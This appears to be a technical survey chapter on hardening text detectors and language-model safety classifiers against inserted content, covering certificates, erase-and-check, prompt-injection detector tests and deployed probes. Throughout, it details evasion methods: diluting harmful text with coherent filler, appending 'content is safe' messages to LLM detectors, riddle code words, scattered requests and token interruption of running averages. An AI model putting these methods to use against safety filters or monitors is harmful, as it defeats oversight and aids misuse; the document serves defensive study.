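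The certificates limit how far words and vectors move, so the 81.7% figure is not the share of verdicts that survive some number of arbitrary inserted words. In the CERT-ED paper, Huang and colleagues converted the Text-CRS guarantee into a number of word edits and got zero for any text longer than two words. The reason may be the limit on reordering, which allows a total movement of at most *n* places for a text of *n* words. A word inserted at the start shifts *n* − 1 words by one place, and the method counts the new word as moving *n* − 1 places. The total, 2(*n* − 1), exceeds *n* whenever *n* is more than two.

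Many other text certificates cover only word replacements, so their guarantees don't hold after even a single insertion. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for language models, also takes a vote over altered copies, but it makes them by masking some words and replacing them with similar ones. Because this can replace an inserted word but not delete it, the proof for randomized deletion doesn't apply.

### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

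Running a large model thousands of times for each text takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of these runs with one run on a thinned copy, and approve the verdict if the model's confidence is above a cutoff. They choose the cutoff using a few hundred unlabelled texts, for which they compute full certificates. Choosing the verdict itself still takes about 50 runs.

The guarantee that takes less computation is that, on average over many future texts, an attack can change the verdict and get the new verdict approved in at most 5% of cases. The table gives the share of news articles that each method classified correctly and approved. CERT-ED's certificates cover edits of any kind, while the method that takes less computation covers only insertions.

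| Number of words | CERT-ED certificate | One-run approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| 1 | 84.7% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 23.5% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The average is also valid only if the texts, before any attack, are typical of those used to choose the cutoff. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the attacker must not control which texts arrive. But a spammer writes the original message as well as the insertions, so they can keep sending the kind for which the method fails. In the paper's image experiments, about 12% of the approvals for pictures of cats and deer were unsafe, compared with 4% for ships. The method that needs less computation is therefore better suited to estimating how robust a classifier is on ordinary mail than to stopping a spammer.

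### Erase-and-check

Voting protects both verdicts against insertions, but a filter for harmful requests needs to protect only the verdict "harmful". *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this in a procedure called erase-and-check. The procedure runs a safety filter on the request and on every version of it with up to *d* tokens erased, and flags the request if the filter flags any of these. The set of requests it flags is the upward closure of the set the filter flags, limited to *d* deletions.

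The guarantee follows because, if an attacker adds at most *d* tokens to a request that the filter flags, one of the erased versions is the original request, which the filter flags. The guarantee does not depend on a vote or threshold, and it holds with certainty if the filter is deterministic.

The work depends on where the attacker can insert tokens. For a request of 100 tokens, the number of versions to check, including the request itself, is:

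| What the attacker can add | Growth with length *n* | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens at the end | *d* | 4 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | *nd* | 298 | 1,811 |
| Two blocks, each up to this size | (*nd*)² | 42,208 | 1.3 million |
| Scattered tokens | *n*^*d* | 166,751 | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. They asked the language model Llama 2 whether each version was harmful, and they trained DistilBERT, a much smaller model, for the same task. Llama 2 flagged 92% of a standard set of harmful requests, and DistilBERT flagged all of them. With either filter, erase-and-check is proven to detect at least as many after any attack within the limit. For comparison, earlier attacks with 20 added tokens had reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful requests to as little as 16%.

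Increasing *d* doesn't lower these detection rates, but it gives the filter more chances to flag a harmless request. If the filter wrongly flagged each version independently with probability 0.1%, the false alarm rate would be 2% for 21 versions and 84% for 1,811. Real versions overlap heavily, so the increase is smaller. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the program classified 97% of safe requests correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, which Kumar and colleagues had also trained on shortened safe requests.

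Erase-and-check can't avoid some false alarms. If its filter flags "how do I kill a child", it also has to flag the harmless question "how do I kill a child process in Linux". Kumar and colleagues generated their own safe requests, and the 97% figure may be too optimistic for users who often ask questions like this.

The paper also proposes faster versions without the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened requests, and it detected more than 90% of requests altered by a common automated attack. The sample would include the exact original request only about 30% of the time, so the filter must often have flagged versions that still contained some of the attacker's tokens.

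### Verified PDF detectors

Counting tokens is a poor way to limit an attacker who adds whole parts of a file. A PDF file is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts, and an attacker can insert a large subtree as easily as a small one. In the RS-Del paper, Huang and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues certified PDF malware detectors against inserted and deleted subtrees. The detectors represent each file by a fixed number of features.

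Limiting how many subtrees an attacker can add to can guarantee detection even if the attacker can insert any number of objects in each. Suppose a detector adds up weights for the objects present in a file and flags the file if the score is 4 or more. A malicious file scores 9. Adding harmless pages can lower the score by at most 3, fonts by at most 4 and metadata by at most 1. An attacker limited to one of these subtrees can lower the score only to 5, so the file is still flagged. An attacker who can add both pages and fonts can lower it to 2, so the guarantee fails if two subtrees are allowed.

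Finding the exact worst case in a neural network can take too long, so Chen and colleagues use convex over-approximation, a method from computer vision. It replaces the set of values that the attacker can produce with a larger set with a simpler shape, and calculates the lowest score in the larger set. If that score is above the threshold, the attacker can't remove the flag. If it isn't, the file may be vulnerable or the approximation may be too loose. Designers can also include the calculated worst case in training, so that the network learns weights for which the proof succeeds more often.

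### Choosing the size of the bound

For randomized deletion, a simple formula shows how large a bound is realistic. If a text has *n* tokens and the base classifier needs about *k* of them to recognise it, the deletion rate can be at most 1 − *k*/*n*. With a threshold of one half, the guarantee then covers at most about

0.69 · n/k

insertions. A 230-word email that needs 23 words can therefore withstand six or seven added words, or 3% of its length.

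A guarantee covering the 149 words of Lowd and Meek's good-word attack on a maximum entropy filter would require deleting more than 99.5% of the email, leaving about one word in each copy. The hidden stories in recent phishing emails also far exceed a six-word limit. Voting may still make such attacks harder. When Huang and colleagues tried six published malware attacks without limiting the number of edits, four succeeded less often against RS-Del than against ordinary MalConv, although the certificate doesn't cover attacks of that size.

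A small bound is realistic when something outside the classifier limits the attacker. For example, a marketplace may allow only ten words in a product title. Erase-and-check can then cover up to three inserted words, anywhere in the title, by checking at most 176 versions. Readability also limits how many visible words a spammer can put inside an offer. It doesn't limit hidden text, so the program should remove hidden text before counting insertions.

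When an attacker can insert only a limited number of tokens, a bounded guarantee has two advantages over a monotone design. It can cover deletions and substitutions, whereas a monotone classifier's proof fails once the attacker removes a token the verdict depended on. It also rules out fewer correct verdicts. A bank's warning that quotes a scam may be 40 words longer than the scam, so a classifier that resists only six insertions can flag the scam and let the warning through, which a monotone classifier can't do. But a classifier guaranteed to resist even one insertion can't detect exact phrases.

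When attackers can easily add unlimited content, as with bytes appended to malware, only the monotone design gives a useful guarantee. A designer who faces attackers both with and without a limit on insertions can run a monotone classifier alongside one with a certified radius, and flag a text if either one does. A flag from the monotone classifier holds however much content is added, and a flag from the other holds up to its certified radius, but the combined system raises the false alarms of both.

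## Testing a text detector against inserted content

Most detectors have neither a monotone design nor a certificate, so a defender has to test whether added text can hide harmful content from them. Many of the tests published in 2026 concern prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or other document so that a language model reading it will follow them. In these tests, the hidden instructions are the harmful content, and the harmless text around them is the added text that may keep the detector from flagging them.

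A defender can run the test as follows:

1. Collect harmless texts of every kind and length that the detector will receive, and set the threshold so that it flags a fixed share of them, such as 1%.
2. Collect harmful texts that the detector flags at this threshold.
3. Add content to each harmful text without removing anything, and confirm that the result is still harmful.
4. Vary the amount, position and kind of the added content.
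5. Make the same additions to harmless texts, and check that the false-alarm rate hasn't changed.
6. Report the average share of harmful texts that stay flagged, and the share that stay flagged after every addition tried.

An average detection rate can be badly misleading on its own. Suppose a defender tries 20 additions on each of 100 harmful texts, and each addition makes the detector miss a different five. On average, 95% of the texts stay flagged. But every text has an addition that gets it past the detector, so the worst-case detection rate is zero.

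### Starting with texts that the detector flags

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three published prompt-injection detectors, each of which estimates the probability of an attack. Some of the test instructions used harmless-sounding words but would still divert a language model from its task. ProtectAI-v2 gave these instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. The larger of two Prompt-Guard-2 models gave them 0.001 and 0.005. Both detectors scored the instructions low inside documents, but only ProtectAI-v2 did so because of the surrounding text. The Prompt-Guard-2 model did not detect them even on their own, so protecting it against insertion would not help.

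Texts labelled as attacks may also be harmless. When Biswas tried the injections on two small language models, only 41% and 43% worked. Added text can also remove the harm. For example, adding "process in Linux" makes the question about killing a child harmless. If such texts stay in the test, a detector that correctly calls them harmless is marked wrong.

### Choosing the added content

In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) built a prompt injection detector for AI assistants that read and send email. It combines word weights with checks such as whether an email asks for an action that the user didn't request. Padding the attacks with random harmless emails did not reduce recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags. Padding them with the harmless emails that it scored as least risky had a modest effect. Recall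 fell when the researchers used their knowledge of the model to add words with strongly negative weights, whether before or after the attack, so a test with random padding alone would have missed this weakness. They give no figures for these effects, but Lowd and Meek found the same pattern in spam filters in 2005.

A defender can read the most damaging words directly from a linear detector's weights, but has to search for them when the detector is a neural network, and may miss the worst ones.

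Whether the added text makes sense can matter more than its length. Biswas surrounded the same instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent harmless document or neutral padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI-v2 gave the instructions an average score of 0.007 in the coherent document, below its detection threshold of 0.028, and 0.600 in the padding, slightly higher than with no added text. A defender who tested only with padding would have concluded that additions make this detector safer. The result covers one detector and short texts, but it is a good reason to include realistic documents in any test.

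If the detector is a language model, the defender should also try inserting text addressed to it. Biswas appended a short message telling the detector that the content was safe, which raised a language model detector's miss rate from 70.8% to 80.9% of attacks. The same message had the opposite effect on the other detectors, probably because it resembled an attack. ProtectAI-v2's miss rate fell from 68.1% to 18.6%, and the larger Prompt-Guard-2's fell from 55.7% to 4.3%.

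### Varying the amount and position

*LongGuard* (2026) describes a test that hides a short labelled text in a long neutral one and varies the total length, the position of the short text and the type of surrounding text. Some of the hidden texts are safe, so the test also measures false alarms. Adding text makes the harmful part a smaller share of the whole and also makes the whole longer, and the test's design distinguishes these two effects. A defender can separate them by lengthening the harmful part in proportion to the rest. If the detector still fails, the cause is probably length.

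The test has to include texts as long as those the detector will receive, because a defence that looks almost perfect on short texts can fail on longer ones. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) kept an attack on an AI paper reviewer fixed and varied only how much of the paper the reviewer received. They tested defences that try to stop a language model from obeying injected instructions, not all of which are detectors. With a defence called MetaSecAlign 8B, the attack never succeeded when the reviewer received only the abstract, but it succeeded 2% of the time with two more sections and 78% with the full paper.

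Harmless text can cause similar failures even when nobody is attacking the detector. Many AI systems fetch documents related to a user's question and put them in the same prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that harmless fetched documents usually made guard models, which label prompts safe or unsafe, miss more unsafe requests. As the number of documents rose from one to ten, the paper's "negative flip ratio" rose from 50.4% to 75.1% for Llama Guard 3 and from 55.1% to 94.7% for Llama Guard 4. The ratio appears to be the share of changed verdicts that went from unsafe to safe, so it doesn't measure how many verdicts changed. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) kept the number of harmful sentences fixed while adding more harmless ones. As the harmless sentences increased, language models found fewer of the harmful ones, and a larger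 share of the sentences they picked out were harmless.

The position of inserted text matters because many detectors read only part of a long document. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) lists the settings of 14 prompt-injection detectors. Following the developers' documentation, the researchers truncated long inputs to ten of them, at 512 tokens for seven and 2,048 for three. These detectors may therefore miss the end of a long document, where an attack can be more effective. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, code review, an injected instruction succeeded 53% of the time at the beginning and 87% at the end.

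The three Prompt-Guard models on the list split long texts into segments of 512 tokens, so a harmful passage can be split between two segments. The defender can test how this affects detection by moving the passage across a boundary a few tokens at a time. Another detector, Sheltron, uses windows of 1,024 tokens that start 768 tokens apart. Neighbouring windows share 256 tokens, so any passage up to that length fits in at least one of them.

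### Holding the false-alarm rate fixed

Biswas set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts. At that threshold, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of harmless documents and missed 69.3% of injections that tried to divert a language model from its task. Resetting the threshold to flag 1% of those documents raised the miss rate to 99.3%, so the original miss rate made the detector look better than it was. The original threshold was also based on only 399 harmless prompts, so about four of them determined its value.

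A detector that takes the highest score over many windows needs particular care. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests such a detector, *DeFuse*, which uses short overlapping windows. The test used 500 harmless emails and 500 emails with an attack in the middle, at each of seven lengths. To catch every attack, DeFuse had to flag one of the 500 harmless emails at 20 words but 148 at 2,000 words. This requirement is strict because the lowest-scoring attack sets the threshold. With no false alarms, DeFuse still caught at least 95.4% of attacks at every length.

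The paper recommends thresholds that depend on length. Padding a text can raise its threshold, so the defender has to test the threshold that applies at each length.

Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The table gives the range across four tasks (reviewing papers, screening résumés, summarising email and reviewing code), with 100 synthetic documents per task:

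| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-based | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding-based | 0% | 100% |
| DistilBERT-based | 100% | 0% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |

Four of the detectors gave every document the same verdict. Reporting only missed attacks would have ranked two of these four as perfect.

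Liu and colleagues also split the documents into segments and flagged a document if the detector flagged any segment. Smaller segments reduced missed attacks but caused many more false alarms, and larger segments did the opposite. No detector had a good balance of errors at any segment size.

These error rates don't show whether a different threshold would have helped, but the defender can find out by measuring how often a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text. In Biswas's tests, the language model used as a detector ranked such pairs correctly 91% of the time, but missed 80.5% of the attacks because its threshold was wrong for documents. A new threshold could fix much of that. ProtectAI-v2 ranked 42% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, so no threshold would have made it useful.

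A test of a detector against inserted content should include harmless texts with the same insertions as a control. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a detector of harmful requests and then put harmless requests inside standard texts that people use to get around a model's safety training. The detector flagged 78% of them because it had learned to recognise the surrounding text. A test with only harmful requests would have shown excellent detection. When the researchers added harmless requests inside such texts to the training data, the false-alarm rate on these requests fell to zero.

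### Comparing average and harm-weighted scores

Bosco and Srinivasan's detector computes a harm score for each token from the internal vectors of a language model, Falcon-Mamba-7B. In one version, it averages these scores over the whole prompt. Suppose a request has *n* tokens with an average score of *h*, and an attacker appends *k* tokens with an average score of *f*. If the old scores don't change, the new average is

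(n · h + k · f) / (n + k).

As *k* grows, this approaches *f*, so the verdict depends increasingly on the filler. If *f* is below the threshold, enough filler hides the request. If *f* is above it, the detector also flags the filler on its own.

With the default threshold of zero, the detector still worked after two added sentences. It flagged 81% of harmful requests after four, 30% after six and 6% after eight. The share of attacks on the language model that succeeded rose from 2.5% after two added sentences to 90% after eight.

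Ordinary harmless prompts scored much lower, around −24. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore lowered the threshold to −18, which gave a false-alarm rate of 1%. The averaging detector then flagged every harmful request they tested, even with 256 harmless sentences added. They conclude that averaging is more robust than it first appears if the threshold is recalibrated, although filler with very low scores could still defeat it.

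The recalibrated detector's perfect result may be a false alarm caused by the filler. The average score levelled off near zero, which is the filler's own average. That is far above −18, so the detector would presumably flag the filler even without a harmful request. Testing the filler alone would show whether it does.

The other version gives more weight to tokens with higher harm scores. If token *t* has the score s_t, the pooled score is

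Σ w_t · s_t, where w_t = exp(τ s_t) / Σ exp(τ s_i),

and a larger τ concentrates the weight more strongly on the highest scores. With 256 added sentences, the pooled score stayed at 57, against a threshold of 6. The researchers also used a search program to find endings that lowered the average score as much as possible:

| Pooling | Threshold | Flagged with harmless sentences added | Flagged with the optimised ending |
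|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Default | 6% after eight sentences | 0% |
| Average | 1% false alarms | 100% after 256 sentences | 100% |
| Harm-weighted | 1% false alarms | 100% after 256 sentences | 100% |

A plain maximum, which some monitors of deployed language models use, also caught every request with the optimised ending. Searching for endings that lowered the harm-weighted score itself also failed.

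The harm-weighted score is only approximately unaffected by dilution, although Bosco and Srinivasan describe it as unaffected "by construction". If τ is 1 and one token scores 10, adding 256 tokens that each score 5 lowers the pooled score from 10 to 6.8, whereas a maximum would stay at 10. Tokens with much lower scores have almost no effect, which is why ordinary filler didn't matter in the experiment.

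The additions in these tests also came after the request, and Falcon-Mamba processes text from left to right, so they couldn't change the request's own scores. With RWKV-6, another left-to-right model, putting harmful requests inside a well-known role-play text cut detection from 100% to zero. That result came from a separate detector and doesn't measure the harm-weighted one, but it shows why a test should include text before the harmful part.

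### Finding the cause of a failure

The way a score changes often indicates why the detector failed:

| Result of the test | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The score falls smoothly as text grows | Averaging | See whether it approaches the filler's own score |
| The score drops suddenly at one length | A window edge or length limit | Move the harmful part across that position, with several kinds of filler |
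| The score depends on the filler's topic at equal length | The detector learned to treat that topic as evidence of harmlessness | Change the topic and keep everything else fixed |
| False alarms increase with length | A maximum over many parts | Test long harmless texts |

The defender should look at scores as well as verdicts. Even when the average score falls smoothly, many texts can cross the threshold at about the same length, and the share of flagged texts then drops steeply. The share flagged by Bosco and Srinivasan's detector fell from 81% to 6% with only four more sentences, although the detector had no length limit in that test.

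Checking the number of tokens in each document can rule out truncation as the reason a detector missed an attack. The longest document with an injection in Biswas's test had 206 tokens, under the detectors' limit of 512, so truncation can't explain the misses. It could explain why the DeBERTa-based detector in Liu and colleagues' test missed every attack and flagged no harmless document, which would happen if it read only the first 512 tokens and the attacks came later. Putting the same attacks at the start of the documents would help test this.

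Liu and colleagues warn that their experiment with longer papers can't separate the effect of dilution from the effect of changes in the relative positions of the instructions. The defender would have to vary these separately to find out how much each contributes.

### What a passed test does not prove

One successful insertion proves that a detector is vulnerable, but a test that finds none doesn't prove that it is robust. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, an attacker can make about five billion different texts by inserting two words into a 100-word message. Even a large test covers only a tiny fraction of them, whereas a certificate for two insertions covers them all.

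The number of starting texts also limits the conclusion. If 100 randomly chosen texts all stay flagged, the true failure rate for such texts could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the additions tested, and only if future attacks resemble the sample.

A detector that passes an insertion test may still fail when an attacker rewrites the harmful part. Biswas used a language model to rephrase injections as ordinary prose, which raised the larger Prompt-Guard-2's miss rate from 59.3% to 98.9%. The rewriting also made the attacks less effective. Against one language model, the success rate fell from 38.5% for the original injections to 15.4% for the versions chosen to evade Prompt-Guard-2. Adding text while leaving the harmful part intact may not weaken an attack in this way.

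Attackers also change their methods. Hashmi and colleagues used data from a two-phase public competition to predict which emails would get past an email assistant's defences. Their F1 score was 82.1 out of 100 when they mixed the phases before splitting the data into training and test sets. It fell to 45.7 when they trained on the first phase and tested on the second. If defenders take all their test attacks from the same source as the training data, they may therefore greatly overestimate how well the detector will handle the next campaign.

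## Deciding what to do when the required judgement cannot be made robust

A bank's warning that quotes a scam is harmless because of the words around the quotation, but a scammer can write those words too. Attackers can also write "I maintain this software" in a request to find its security flaws, or "this is for a training course" in a request for a phishing email. They will add such context if a detector accepts it, but a detector that ignores it will flag honest people.

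Some excuses remove the harm from a request, as "process in Linux" does in a question about killing a child. Others are only claims about the sender. A maintainer and a thief can send identical requests to find flaws in the same program. A classifier that reads only the text gives both the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong even if it is robust to insertions.

Suppose 1,000 maintainers a day use such an excuse and no attackers do. Accepting it then does no harm. If ten attackers learn to use it, about 1% of the requests with the excuse are harmful, and flagging them all makes sense if a missed attack does more damage than 100 false alarms. A missed attack is probably that harmful when it provides help with a biological weapon, but not when it is spam. To decide how to treat an excuse, the designer therefore has to weigh the harm from each kind of mistake as well as the classifier's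 accuracy.

### Accepting the false alarms

Developers of the most capable language models accept many false alarms on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the "safety margin" around Claude Fable 5, a language model with strong hacking skills. Its classifiers block ambiguous requests, such as those to find vulnerabilities, and some that are probably harmless. An attacker whose wording fools the classifiers slightly therefore tends to get help only with requests in this margin, which does little damage. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the classifiers, Anthropic trained a new one that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

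A margin can give a guarantee if the designer knows how far an excuse can lower a score. If the classifier flags scores of at least τ, and no excuse lowers a score by more than δ, then every request that scores at least τ + δ stays flagged when an excuse is added. Neural classifiers rarely come with a proven δ, so designers usually have to set the margin by testing and judgement.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Two months after the launch, the company had rewritten the classifier's rules, retrained it and cut flagged biology requests by about 85%. The classifier still flags virology, toxicology and molecular design. Better training could stop it flagging questions about lab results, which are plainly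 harmless, but not requests that would be equally useful for making a vaccine or a weapon.

Designers can also make each false alarm less harmful. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to the current version, Fable 5.2, and passes most flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. An honest user whose request is flagged then still gets an answer, though from the weaker model. This works when the harm depends on the stronger model's abilities. Moving a message to a spam folder is less effective, because the recipient can still open it and click the link.

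### Taking excuses from channels the attacker cannot write

A detector can be robust to what the attacker writes and still accept excuses from elsewhere. Let *x* be the text that the attacker controls and *z* the information that the attacker can't change, such as a verified sender address. The designer requires

s(x′, z) ≥ s(x, z) whenever insertion turns x into x′,

and lets the score depend on *z* in any way. The scam and the bank's warning are then no longer a violating pair, because they arrive with different values of *z*. A scammer who copies the whole warning still gets flagged, unless the scammer can send it from the bank's own address. Anyone who takes over that address can send the bare scam as well, because a robust detector that clears the warning from the bank must also clear the scam from the bank.

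Few signals are impossible to fake, but many are expensive. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, examined 6,125 offers of Twitter accounts on an underground forum and found that accounts with more followers cost more. They therefore let the score of their spam account detector fall as an account gains followers or gets older. The score must not fall when the account posts a larger share of links, which costs a spammer nothing to change. They define five properties, each of which must hold for every possible input and not only for the inputs in a test:

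- **Monotonicity:** the score never falls, or never rises, as a chosen feature increases.
- **Stability:** changing a cheap feature to any value moves the score by at most a fixed amount.
- **High confidence:** if the detector is at least 98% sure that an account is malicious, changing cheap features can't remove the flag.
- **Redundancy:** to remove such a confident flag, the attacker has to change features in every one of several groups.
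- **Small neighbourhood:** if no feature changes by more than a small fraction of its usual spread, the score changes only slightly.

The high-confidence property is a good way to handle excuses. If we treat "this is for a training course" as an easily inserted feature, it can decide a borderline case but can't clear a request that the detector flags with high confidence.

Chen and colleagues build their detector from if-then rules whose values add up to a score. A solver searches for two inputs that break a property. The training program then adds a constraint that excludes this pair, retrains the rules and runs the search again, until the solver proves that no such pair is left. The results for spam accounts were:

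| Detector | Spam accounts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision trees | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Monotone decision trees | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Linear model with non-negative weights | 70.1% | 2.4% |
| If-then rules with all five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% |

Monotonicity barely reduced the trees' accuracy, partly because the designers chose a direction for only six of the 15 features. Enforcing all five properties reduced accuracy more, and training such rules typically took 29 hours instead of a minute. The solver had to handle only 15 numbers per account, and proving the same properties for a large language model that reads free text would be far harder.

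For language models, the usual trusted channel is the user's identity. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, security professionals can apply for more permissive access, and OpenAI reduces classifier refusals for those it has vetted. Anthropic has also begun to consider "account trust signals". These schemes exclude honest people who can't or won't prove who they are, and anyone who steals a vetted account gains its privileges. Sometimes no trusted channel exists. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

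Software can also discard a trusted channel. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) explain in *PromptShield* that applications usually join their own instructions and outside data into a single string before sending it to a language model. The developer wrote the instructions, but an attacker may have written the data. A detector that received the two separately could accept "translate these examples of phishing" from the developer and ignore the same words in an email. A detector that receives only the joined string has to guess which parts came from the developer.

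### Limiting length and format

A length limit reduces false alarms from robust rules, because shorter texts contain fewer scattered patterns by chance. It also leaves the attacker less room for padding. A plain-text field removes most of the formatting tricks that hide text.

The length limit has to apply to everything that reaches the recipient, not only to what the detector reads. Such limits suit comment fields and product listings, but not coding assistants, whose users submit whole programs. In a chat, attackers can get around them by spreading a request over several messages. A detector that reads the whole conversation would catch this, but it would again have to judge long texts.

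### Judging the answer as well as the request

An attacker can lie about the purpose of a request, but the answer has to contain the help they want. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) examines an older Anthropic system with separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Attackers evaded it by scattering a harmful question among the functions of a harmless-looking program and asking the model to reassemble it. They also got the model to answer in code words. In one example, the attacker uses a riddle to ask how to make "winter's breath", meaning hydrochloric acid, and the answer looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the riddle.

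The replacement is an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then checks the answer against it as the model writes. A monotone classifier can use context that makes an answer look worse, as in the riddle, because it may flag a riddle and an answer together even if it flags neither alone. Monotonicity only prevents it from using context to clear text it would otherwise flag.

Paid testers tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of the questions. The testers found 13 such weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000, or about half as many per attempt. With so few cases, the difference could easily be luck. If every attempt had the same chance of success against both systems,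 the exchange classifier would do at least this well about a quarter of the time.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older system. It also reads the attacker's prompt, so an excuse in the prompt may affect how it classifies the answer. A designer can add a second classifier that reads only the answer, and block the answer if either classifier flags it.

Even a successful disguise can make the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this variation is a concern because attackers can look for disguises that reduce accuracy less.

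Some systems can control the effect directly. An email assistant can ask its user for approval before it sends anything, regardless of what an incoming message says. This protects users who read the request before approving it.

### Combining two detectors

Designers often hope that a second detector will remove a robust detector's false alarms. How they combine the two determines whether the robustness guarantee still holds.

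Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A monotone detector flags 95 of the harmful requests and 19,998 (2%) of the 999,900 harmless ones. About one flag in 211 is correct. At two minutes per flag, human review would take about 670 hours.

The designer then adds a detector that reads context. It flags 90 of the harmful requests, 86 of which the monotone detector also flags. It also flags 1,000 harmless requests, 200 of which the monotone detector also flags. The last column below assumes the worst case, in which attackers find an excuse that always fools the context-reading detector without making the request less harmful.

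| When the system flags a request | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged despite the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monotone detector flags it | 19,998 | 95 | 95 |
| The context-reading detector flags it | 1,000 | 90 | 0 |
| Either detector flags it | 20,798 | 99 | 95 |
| Both detectors flag it | 200 | 86 | 0 |

Requiring both detectors to flag a request removes 99% of the monotone detector's false alarms, but it also removes the guarantee, because the attacker only has to fool the weaker detector. If either flag is enough, the guarantee still holds for the 95 requests that the monotone detector catches, but the system raises the false alarms of both detectors. Requiring both flags is safe only if both detectors are monotone, or if the second one relies on something the attacker can't write, such as a vetted account.

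One compromise is a system with three outcomes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs little compute, clears requests with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. That detector isn't monotone, but if it were, no insertion could remove its flags. In the example, the designer could set the upper threshold so that the monotone detector flags 60 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests by itself. The context-reading detector would decide the other 35 harmful and 18,998 harmless requests. If it flags 30 of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones, the system catches 90 harmful requests with 1,190 false alarms, and 60 of the 90 stay flagged whatever excuse the attacker adds.

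Existing systems put more weight on avoiding false alarms. In Cunningham and colleagues' final design, the first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal vectors that the guarded model computes anyway. It sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. For a million requests, that is 55,000 checks and 500 refusals. The final score is

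0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score),

so a very confident probe can outvote a classifier that has accepted an excuse.

If an attacker fools the probe, the input never reaches the larger classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned about this in an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Their two-stage systems sometimes beat the strong classifier alone because the weak stage happened to screen out some of its false alarms. They had not tested any of the systems against direct attacks, and cautioned that the advantage might disappear under attack.

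The rarity of attacks also limits detectors of prompt injection. Jacob and colleagues therefore evaluate these detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, their detector caught 65.3% of injections, and the best earlier one caught 9.4%. If 100 of a million requests contained injections, Jacob and colleagues' detector would find about 65 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 16 would be correct. It would also miss about 35 injections even if attackers never tried to evade it.

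### How deployed probes handle long inputs

Google uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues hid such requests in prompts full of code, and built harmless prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in the same way. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts.

| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
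|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of several maximums | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Sum of several maximums, trained as a weighted average | 0.0% | 44.0% |

A sum of maximums has the same form as the detectors that provably resist insertion. But here each token's vector depends on the text before it, so the proof covers only text added at the end. The maximums also raised many false alarms on long harmless prompts, where a few of the million tokens are likely to score high by chance.

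Averaging over ten tokens removes most of these isolated peaks. Training on long prompts worked about equally well but cost 22 times as much.

Smoothing has a weakness of its own. The earlier Anthropic probes compute a running average,

E_t = ½ · s_t + ½ · E_(t−1), starting from E_0 = 0,

and take its highest value as the score of the prompt. If every token of a harmful passage scores 1, the average climbs to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. If the attacker puts a token that scores 0 after each harmful one, and the other scores don't change, the average never exceeds two-thirds. A threshold of 0.8 would catch the original passage and miss the interrupted one. The designer has to choose between false alarms from single tokens and misses when an attacker breaks a passage up.

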